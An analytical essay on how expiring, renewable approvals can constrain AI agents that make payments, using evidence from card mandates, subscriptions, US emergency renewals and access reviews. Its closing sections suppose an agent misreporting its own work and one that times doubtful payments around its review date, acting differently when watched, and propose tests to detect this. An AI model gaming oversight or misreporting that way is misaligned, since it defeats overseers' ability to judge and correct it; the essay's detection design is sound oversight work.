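A company that uses a standing approval can limit how much authority the agent holds at any one time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design, AgentBound, that does this on two levels.

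At the upper level, the owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets the most the agent may do, how often it runs and a fixed expiry date. This delegation only permits AgentBound's software to issue a task delegation at the start of each cycle, and the agent can't use it to act. The task delegation has its own identifier, a narrower scope and a short lifetime, and it refers to the exact version of the owner's rules in force at that moment.

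If the finance manager signed a three-month delegation for the Friday run, the software would issue 13 task delegations, one for each run. Anyone who stole one could use it only briefly. If she lowered the payment limit on a Wednesday, Friday's run would follow the new limit without anyone setting up the task again. If she revoked the standing delegation, the next run would get no authorization. A change made during a run is harder to handle, because the task delegation refers to the rules as they stood when the run began.

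When the software issues a task delegation, it checks that the standing delegation is still valid, fetches the current rules and continues without a person deciding anything. The 13 authorizations therefore rest on one human decision, and none of them is a re-authorization.

A person may still have to approve a particular action. AgentBound checks each action against the delegated permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the receiving system. Each check can permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and the strictest result applies. If the manager's rules require review for new accounts, AgentBound doesn't run the packaging payment until she approves it. When nobody responds, the design therefore safely holds the actions that the rules identify, but it lets everything else through.

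Kaul and colleagues have not tested the design. They define a benchmark, with measures such as the share of rule-breaking actions that get through, and leave the results for a later release. They also assume that the rules are good and exclude attacks through planted text. The design's clearest benefit is that the manager can quickly withdraw or change a standing approval once she notices a problem, but a fresh authorization every Friday doesn't make her more likely to notice one.

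### Recurring card payments in India

India has used a veto window and a threshold for fresh approval on a very large scale. In August 2019, its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, issued a circular called *Processing of e-mandate on cards for recurring transactions*. An e-mandate is a standing approval that lets a merchant charge a card repeatedly, such as for a subscription.

The cardholder registers the mandate with an additional factor of authentication, such as a one-time code. If the charges vary, she sets a maximum. At least 24 hours before each charge, her bank has to send her a notice with the merchant, the amount, the date and the reason. She can then refuse that charge or end the whole mandate, though she has to authenticate again to do so. If she does nothing, the charge goes through, unless it is above a limit set by the central bank. In that case, the bank can't make the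 payment until she authenticates it.

The central bank has since raised the limit several times:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| September 2019 | Fresh authentication for charges above ₹2,000 |
| January 2021 | Limit raised to ₹5,000 |
| June 2022 | Limit raised to ₹15,000 |
| December 2023 | Limit raised to ₹100,000 for mutual funds, insurance premiums and credit card bills |
| August 2024 | No advance notice needed for automatic top-ups of road-toll accounts and transit cards |

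A monthly charge of ₹4,200 would have needed a fresh code each time under the first limit, but only a notice under the second. The top-ups no longer require even a notice, because they happen whenever the balance runs low and nobody can announce them a day ahead. A driver who had to wait 24 hours for a top-up could be stuck at a toll gate.

In March 2021, the central bank postponed the deadline for the new system by six months because some banks and merchants weren't ready, and warned of "possible large-scale customer inconvenience and default". Many card subscriptions failed when the rules took full effect that October. Failures caused by a missing connection between a bank and a merchant aren't evidence of whether cardholders wanted to pay. The notice itself didn't cause these failures either, since a bank that had built the system could send notices and process the charges.

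Cardholders nevertheless came to use the system widely. The central bank counted 62.5 million registered mandates in June 2022 and 85 million in December 2023, when payments under them totaled about ₹28 billion a month. That is an average of roughly ₹330 per mandate, far below the limits, so most charges probably went through without a new decision by the cardholder.

These totals don't show how many people read the notices or cancelled a charge because of one. A rise in cancellations could come from higher subscription prices as easily as from better notices. The totals also can't show whether the rules reduced fraud, because other measures could have reduced it too. India already required additional authentication for ordinary online card payments, and between 2020 and 2022 the central bank gave cardholders switches to turn off online use and stopped merchants from storing card numbers.

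The June 2022 change offers a better way to find out, because it moved charges between ₹5,000 and ₹15,000 from fresh authentication to notice alone, while the rules for smaller charges stayed the same. If banks released their records, researchers could compare how refusals, failed payments and disputes changed in the two groups. A rise in disputes among the larger charges, with no similar rise among the smaller ones, would suggest that fresh approval had been stopping payments cardholders didn't want.

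## When renewing a standing approval constrains an agent

Suppose the finance manager's three-month approval of the Friday supplier payments is about to expire. If she reads the renewal request and decides, opt-in and automatic renewal lead to the same result. If she does nothing, the agent stops paying suppliers under opt-in renewal but continues under automatic renewal. Her failure to respond then determines what happens on thirteen Fridays instead of one.

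### A simple model

Suppose a company has 100 standing approvals due for renewal, each with its own reviewer. Sixty of the approvals should continue. Half of the reviewers do nothing, whether or not their approval should continue, and the other half judge correctly.

| Approvals | Opt-in renewal | Automatic renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good ones that continue | 30 | 60 |
| Good ones that end | 30 | 0 |
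| Bad ones that continue | 0 | 20 |
| Bad ones that end | 40 | 20 |

So 30% of approvals continue under opt-in renewal and 80% under automatic renewal. More generally, if a is the share of approvals that deserve to continue and i is the share of reviewers who do nothing, the share that continues is:

Opt-in renewal: (1 − i)·a

Automatic renewal: 1 − (1 − i)(1 − a)

The second is larger than the first by i, whatever the value of a. In the example, automatic renewal continues 50 more approvals, the 50 that nobody looked at.

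Opt-in renewal wrongly ends i·a of the approvals (30%), while automatic renewal wrongly continues i·(1 − a) of them (20%). Both rates are proportional to i, so it doesn't affect which policy does less harm. Opt-in renewal does less harm if wrongly continuing an approval is more than a/(1 − a) times as harmful as wrongly ending one. That threshold is 1.5 times when 60% of approvals are good (a = 0.6) and 19 times when 95% are. A company might therefore let an agent's permission to read a shared calendar renew automatically, but not its permission to pay suppliers.

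The model may overstate how carefully the reviewers who answer judge each approval, since many of them may approve by reflex. If all of them do, opt-in renewal continues 50 approvals and ends 50, with 30 good and 20 bad in each group. Ending half of the approvals could look like strict oversight in an annual report, but nobody has refused any of them, and the selection is no better than chance. A company should therefore record refusals and lapses separately.

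Another assumption in the model is that reviewers neglect good and bad approvals at the same rate. They may neglect good ones less often, because people tend to notice when something they use stops working. If reviewers neglect 20% of the good approvals and 80% of the bad ones, opt-in renewal wrongly ends 12 of the 100, and automatic renewal wrongly continues 32. In that case, a reviewer's failure to respond is a fairly good sign that nobody needs the approval.

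How often an approval must be renewed also matters. If reviewers miss 10% of renewals, a good approval due for renewal every quarter has a 34% chance of lapsing at least once in a year. Yearly renewal lowers that chance to 10%, but a bad approval can then run for up to twelve months before anyone has to review it.

### Subscriptions and new payment cards

Most subscriptions renew automatically. But when a subscriber's payment card expires or is stolen, she usually has to opt in to renewal that month by giving the company the new card's details, or the subscription ends.

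Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this to study ten large subscription services in the United States, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. Their data came from a payment card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. They followed people who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In an ordinary month, the services lost about 2% of their original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, they lost about 8% a month. (The drop is spread over two months because the data don't show exactly when the new card arrived.)

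The researchers couldn't link accounts held by the same person, so they can't rule out that some of these people moved the subscription to a different card. But spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new card, which suggests that most people hadn't switched to a different card.

It is harder to say how many of the subscribers who left had decided to. The researchers fitted two models, and both fit the data well. In the first, subscribers forget about the service in most months but always think about it when the card changes, so anyone who leaves has decided to. In the second, subscribers think about it every month but dislike the effort of changing anything, so some keep a service they don't want rather than cancel it, and some lose a service they do want rather than type in a card number. The researchers think forgetting is probably more important, but they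 call the evidence circumstantial.

In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain draws the stronger conclusion that most long-time subscribers would not sign up again if somebody suddenly cancelled their subscription. That seems right for some of the ten services. But about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months the study covered. Some of those people may have left on purpose, for example between seasons of a television series, while others may have lost a service they wanted.

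A company can't tell how many useful approvals would lapse by looking at approvals that renew automatically. Ericson points out in a theoretical paper, *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision*, that under automatic renewal, forgetting and the nuisance of making a change both lead people to keep the contract they have. The two lead to different behaviour only when the contract ends unless people renew it. To find out how many useful approvals would lapse, the company has to let some expire and see who complains.

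In the forgetting model, subscribers paid attention in 18% of months on average, ranging from about 5% to 50% across services. At the average rate, someone who no longer wants a service takes five to six months to decide about it. This inattention made the services' revenue 87% higher on average than it would have been with fully attentive subscribers. In the effort model, the increase was 120%.

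Einav and colleagues also simulated a rule that would make subscribers choose again every six months. It would cut the extra revenue by 45% in the first model and 48% in the second. That revenue comes from months when people paid for something they would otherwise have dropped, so as a rough estimate, making standing approvals expire after six months would cut the time that unwanted ones stay in force by about half. But the simulation keeps prices and the original group of subscribers the same, and no company tested the rule.

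### What people do when they expect to forget

Automatic renewal can also affect whether people sign up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested this with a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, 1.39 million readers who reached the paywall were randomly assigned one of eight trial offers. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99).

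After the trial, the price for everyone was €19.99 for the first two months and then €34.99 a month. Readers had to phone, write a letter, email or use a contact page to cancel, but they could renew a trial that had ended by clicking a link.

During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. If readers had ignored the future or trusted themselves to cancel in time, the two kinds of offer would have been about equally popular. For several months afterwards, readers who had seen the automatically renewing offers spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers than readers who had seen the other kind, because many of those who had signed up didn't cancel. They barely used the website, so they probably weren't staying because they had come to like the paper. After a year, the difference reversed. Over the whole period, including 20 months after the trial, automatic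 renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%.

The researchers estimate that 45–65% of readers were inert, meaning that in any month they had an 81–85% chance of not cancelling a subscription they wanted to cancel. That is close to the card study's finding that people failed to pay attention in about 82% of months. The researchers also estimate that 83–92% of the inert readers knew about their inertia and took it into account.

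These estimates depend on a model in which each inert reader either knows exactly how inert she is or has no idea, and most people are probably somewhere in between. The drop in sign-ups doesn't depend on the model, because it comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups. The estimated percentages also describe a small group, because only 0.28% of readers subscribed during the trial period. The researchers excluded one of the eight offers from the main analysis because of a technical error.

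A newspaper that looked only at people who took the trial would have missed this drop. Among them, the share who became paying subscribers for at least a month was thirteen times as high with automatic renewal. A company could make the same mistake if it judged a renewal policy by the approvals in force, because it wouldn't see those managers declined to grant.

The experiment suggests that expiry dates on standing approvals might make people more willing to delegate work to an agent. A manager who would never give an agent permanent access to the payment tool might agree to three months, and the agent could then do useful work. But she might also approve something she hasn't thought through because the approval will expire anyway, which would lower a, the share of approvals that deserve to continue.

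The newspaper's readers also had a strong reason to think ahead, because they would pay €34.99 a month if they forgot. The finance manager is spending the company's money. If she forgets that an agent still has access to the payment tool, she may face no consequences, or she may lose her job after a fraud that she considers very unlikely. I expect that managers would plan for their own forgetfulness much less than these readers did.

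### How strong defaults are in general

Subscriptions are one example of a default, the outcome people get if they don't choose. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in total and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. But results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people moved away from the default.

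Researchers also disagree about how far to trust such averages, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) stated their conclusion in the title of a letter about a broader meta-analysis of nudges, a group of techniques that includes defaults: *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that hundreds of studies of different techniques in different populations can't all have the same effect, so one average is a poor guide to any particular technique.

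That is a good reason to rely instead on the two subscription studies, which examine what happens when a continuing arrangement comes up for renewal and don't average over unrelated experiments. But the loss of subscribers at card replacement differed considerably between the ten services. A company's own value of i could easily be 5% or 60%, so the company would have to measure it.

### Yearly renewal of US national emergencies

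A US president can gain special powers, such as the power to block a foreign government's property, by declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the President publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces the message that extended for another year the emergency used to impose the April 2025 tariffs.

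The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the declarations and what became of them. The first 89 entries run from November 1979 to July 2025. By June 2026, 38 of those emergencies had ended:

| How the emergency ended | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The President ended it by order | 32 |
| Congress passed a resolution to end it | 1 |
| Nobody continued it | 5 |

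At least two of the five lapses changed little. One ended an emergency over Russian uranium, but the President had already declared a new one with the same practical effect. Another ended an emergency over Iran, whose trade restrictions the President had revoked decades ago. Four of the 32 orders also changed little, because each ended an emergency that a new declaration on the same subject replaced.

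The 38 endings are also few compared with the yearly renewals, which number roughly 800 going by the dates on the list. The Iran emergency of 1979 accounts for 46 of them.

In the model's terms, i is close to zero, because the government has staff who know the deadlines and a notice takes them little work. When almost nobody stays silent, opt-in and automatic renewal give almost the same result, and the outcome depends mostly on how the reviewer judges. A company with a diligent compliance department could easily end up in this position, with every renewal on time and hardly any refusals.

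But the deadline does seem to have prompted some decisions. Ten of the 32 orders came on the anniversary or in the seven days before it. If presidents had ignored the anniversary, we would expect about one. For example, President Biden ended the emergency over Zimbabwe on March 4, 2024, two days before its 21st anniversary. Presidents may have made some of these decisions earlier and waited for the date. Still, ten is too many to be a coincidence, and it's the best evidence in these records that having to renew something can lead a person to end it.

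Presidents sometimes renew emergencies even when they have new information. Diamond (2026) describes two examples in *One Emergency After Another*. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the President couldn't use his emergency powers to impose global tariffs, but in March he continued the emergency behind those tariffs. He also extended the national energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. His administration was trying to block new wind power at the time, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency about insufficient energy.

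Diamond is a critic of the administration, and an emergency can serve purposes other than the one that gets the most attention. A simpler explanation, which covers presidents of both parties, is that the person who uses the powers also decides whether they continue. Ending an emergency over a hostile government means giving up sanctions that may be useful in a negotiation, and it may look weak, while continuing the emergency only requires sending a notice.

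Congress was supposed to check this. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* describes six-month review periods in which Congress can consider ending an emergency. Originally, both chambers could vote to end one without the President's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court found that kind of vote unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers if the President vetoes its resolution. A fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, says that administrations routinely renew emergencies without deliberation in Congress.

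H.R. 3908, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would initially limit a new emergency declaration to 20 session or legislative days. If extending it then required a vote of Congress, the emergency would still end by default, but someone other than its main user, the president, would have to act to keep it going.

According to the Brennan Center, a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. Presidents have continued it every year since as if it had never lapsed. A lapse like this doesn't harm people who wanted the emergency to continue, but it doesn't constrain anyone either. To constrain an agent, an approval has to expire in the software that makes the payments, not only in a policy document.

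### Medicaid, catheters and employees' access

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, still qualifies. Someone can lose coverage because the state finds her ineligible, or because she didn't return a form, in which case the state hasn't judged whether she qualifies.

A person who doesn't return the form may have found other insurance and ignored the letter. But if she still qualifies and needs Medicaid, ending her coverage is a mistake by the programme's own standards, and she may go without treatment until somebody corrects it.

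Medicaid differs from an approval gate because the person who has to respond is the person who benefits, while the state decides whether to renew. The closest equivalent for an agent is a renewal request sent to a manager who has left the company. States also avoid many lapses by using wage records and other data they already hold to renew people without sending them a form. A company can similarly use software to check the facts it already has on record and ask the manager only about the rest.

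Hospitals can handle a similar problem differently. Staff may leave a urinary catheter in after the patient stops needing it, which increases the risk of infection. A stop order in the patient's records can require nurses to remove the catheter once none of the listed reasons for keeping it still applies.

Under such an order, the nurse is at the patient's bedside, has a short checklist, and can remove the catheter without first persuading a doctor. If she removes one by mistake, the patient has to have it inserted again. The nurse decides on each removal using written criteria, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if catheters were removed whenever nobody answered a message.

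Companies' reviews of employee access are the closest parallel to standing approvals for agents. Every quarter or year, a manager gets a list of people and the systems they can use, and confirms or removes each entry. If the manager doesn't respond, a company using Microsoft's Entra software can choose to have the access left unchanged, removed, or approved, or to follow a recommendation based on whether the person has signed in recently. The last option reflects the idea that a missing response is a stronger reason to remove access when nobody has been using it.

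Companies rarely publish the results of such reviews, so it's hard to say how often access is removed because a reviewer decided it should be and how often because no one responded. An accountant who wrongly loses access to the ledger on the last day of the month will call the help desk within minutes, but an agent might just report that a tool returned an error and continue with something else.

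### Conditions for a useful renewal

All of this evidence comes from people and institutions. None of it comes from AI agents, so it can only suggest when renewal is likely to constrain one. Four conditions seem to matter:

- Silence ends the approval.
- The reviewer can afford to refuse.
- The reviewer has information that she didn't have last time.
- She gets few enough requests to consider each one.

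If an approval continues unless someone objects, a reviewer who reads the notice can still end it. But the subscription studies suggest that most people who want to end something don't do it in any given month. An expiry date ends the approvals that everybody has forgotten, but it can also end good ones, just as someone who still qualifies for Medicaid can lose coverage by not returning a form.

The other three conditions determine whether a reviewer ever refuses on the merits. Presidents nearly always answer in time and nearly always renew, because only refusing has a downside for them. Subscribers with a new card can leave without any trouble, and many do.

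New information can come simply from using a product. After a year, a subscriber knows whether she watches the channel, which she could only guess when she signed up. If a renewal request gives the finance manager only what she knew three months ago, she will give the same answer if she is consistent. Her approval could still be correct, but renewing it only updates its date.

The number of renewal requests matters for the same reasons as at any approval gate. One renewal can replace 156 separate payment approvals in a quarter, but a company can easily lose that advantage. Forty agents with five standing approvals each would produce 200 renewals every quarter, and if they all arrive in the last week of March, the reviewers will probably clear them in an afternoon.

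### Renewing the invoice agent's approval every quarter

For the invoice agent, the company should start with the cost of a lapse. If the manager misses the deadline and all twelve payments go out a week late, the lapse costs about €523, the figure from the week of her holiday. Suppose a bad approval leads to one false payment of €4,200 in the following quarter. Under the model's rule, opt-in renewal is then cheaper as long as fewer than about 89% of such approvals deserve to continue.

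That is not very reassuring, since most approvals for a well-tested agent probably deserve to continue. But the company can lower the cost of a lapse. When the approval expires, the agent could keep matching invoices and preparing payments, and a deputy could approve each payment until somebody renews the approval. If that takes an hour of the deputy's time, worth perhaps €50, opt-in renewal is cheaper unless more than about 99% of approvals deserve to continue.

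The same fallback makes it practical to refuse renewal. If it takes an hour of somebody's time each Friday, the manager can refuse for a month while she finds out why the agent paid one supplier twice. Without a fallback, she would have to tell twelve suppliers that they won't get paid, so she would renew. She should also be able to renew on narrower terms, such as a lower payment limit or no permission to pay new accounts. A finance manager usually has this easy middle option, while a president worried about looking weak does not.

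Two weeks before the expiry date, she should get a short report on the quarter that contains:

- every account that the agent paid for the first time
- payments that a supplier disputed or the company had to correct
- changes to the agent's model, tools or rules since the last renewal
- parts of the approval that the agent never used
- the result of a check on a random sample of payments, done by someone who compared them with the suppliers' own statements

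The last item probably matters most, because the others come from the company's records, where a successful fraud may look normal. With 156 payments in a quarter, a sample of 20 has only about a 13% chance of including one particular bad payment, so it would miss most isolated frauds. A sample is much better at catching a repeated fault, such as an agent that ignores credit notes from every supplier. If the fault affects 10% of payments, a sample of 20 has almost a 90% chance of including at least one. The company should check all payments to new accounts, since they are few and carry most of the risk.

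The agent shouldn't write the report, because it would be describing its own work to the person deciding whether it may continue. The checklist experiment with Magentic-UI showed how misleading such an account can be. Software can produce most of the list from the bank's records and the approval log.

The unused parts need no decision. Einav and colleagues suggest that a subscription service could ask for active renewal only from customers who have stopped using it. A company can go further with an agent and let any permission lapse that the agent hasn't used for a quarter. An agent that has never issued a refund can lose the refund tool without anybody reading a request. This removes the permissions that would be most useful to an attacker and least missed by the company, and it leaves the manager with one question about the Friday payments. Somebody should still renew permissions that are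 meant to be used rarely, such as permission to shut down a system in an emergency.

The company also has to decide who can renew the approval. The agent saves the manager several hours a month by making the payments, so she has some of a president's reasons to renew. Someone in internal audit would have less to lose by refusing, but would know less about the suppliers. For a small company, the manager's decision and the outside check of the sample are probably enough. For an agent that pays millions, the auditor should have to agree as well.

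A quarterly renewal can't replace the other gates. If the agent pays a fraudster in the second week, the money will be gone long before the report arrives. The payment to the new account still needs its own approval before it goes out, and the manager must be able to end the standing approval at any time. Renewal adds a date on which somebody has to consider the whole arrangement, including the small payments that never came up for approval.

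### How to test it on agents

A company with many agents could test renewal directly by randomly assigning half of its low-risk standing approvals to opt-in renewal and half to automatic renewal, then counting refusals, lapses and harmful actions over a year. The difference between the two groups in the share of approvals that continue would estimate i. The number of lapsed approvals that somebody restores within a few weeks would be a rough count of the good ones that ended by mistake.

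The company should also show some reviewers, chosen at random, the report's full list and others only a button. If both groups refuse equally often, either the report contains nothing useful or nobody is reading it. To find out which, the company could include an obvious problem in a few test reports and see who renews anyway.

Studies of subscribers and presidents can't show whether an agent would act differently if it knew when its approval expired. An agent may be able to read that date. If it expects a report on its work, it might behave more carefully in the last weeks of a quarter, or postpone a doubtful payment until after the renewal. A company could check for this by comparing the agent's payments just before and just after each renewal, and by withholding the date from some copies of the agent. If the copies that know the date postpone more of their doubtful payments until after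 it, the company should choose the weeks it samples at random and keep the agent from seeing which weeks it chose.
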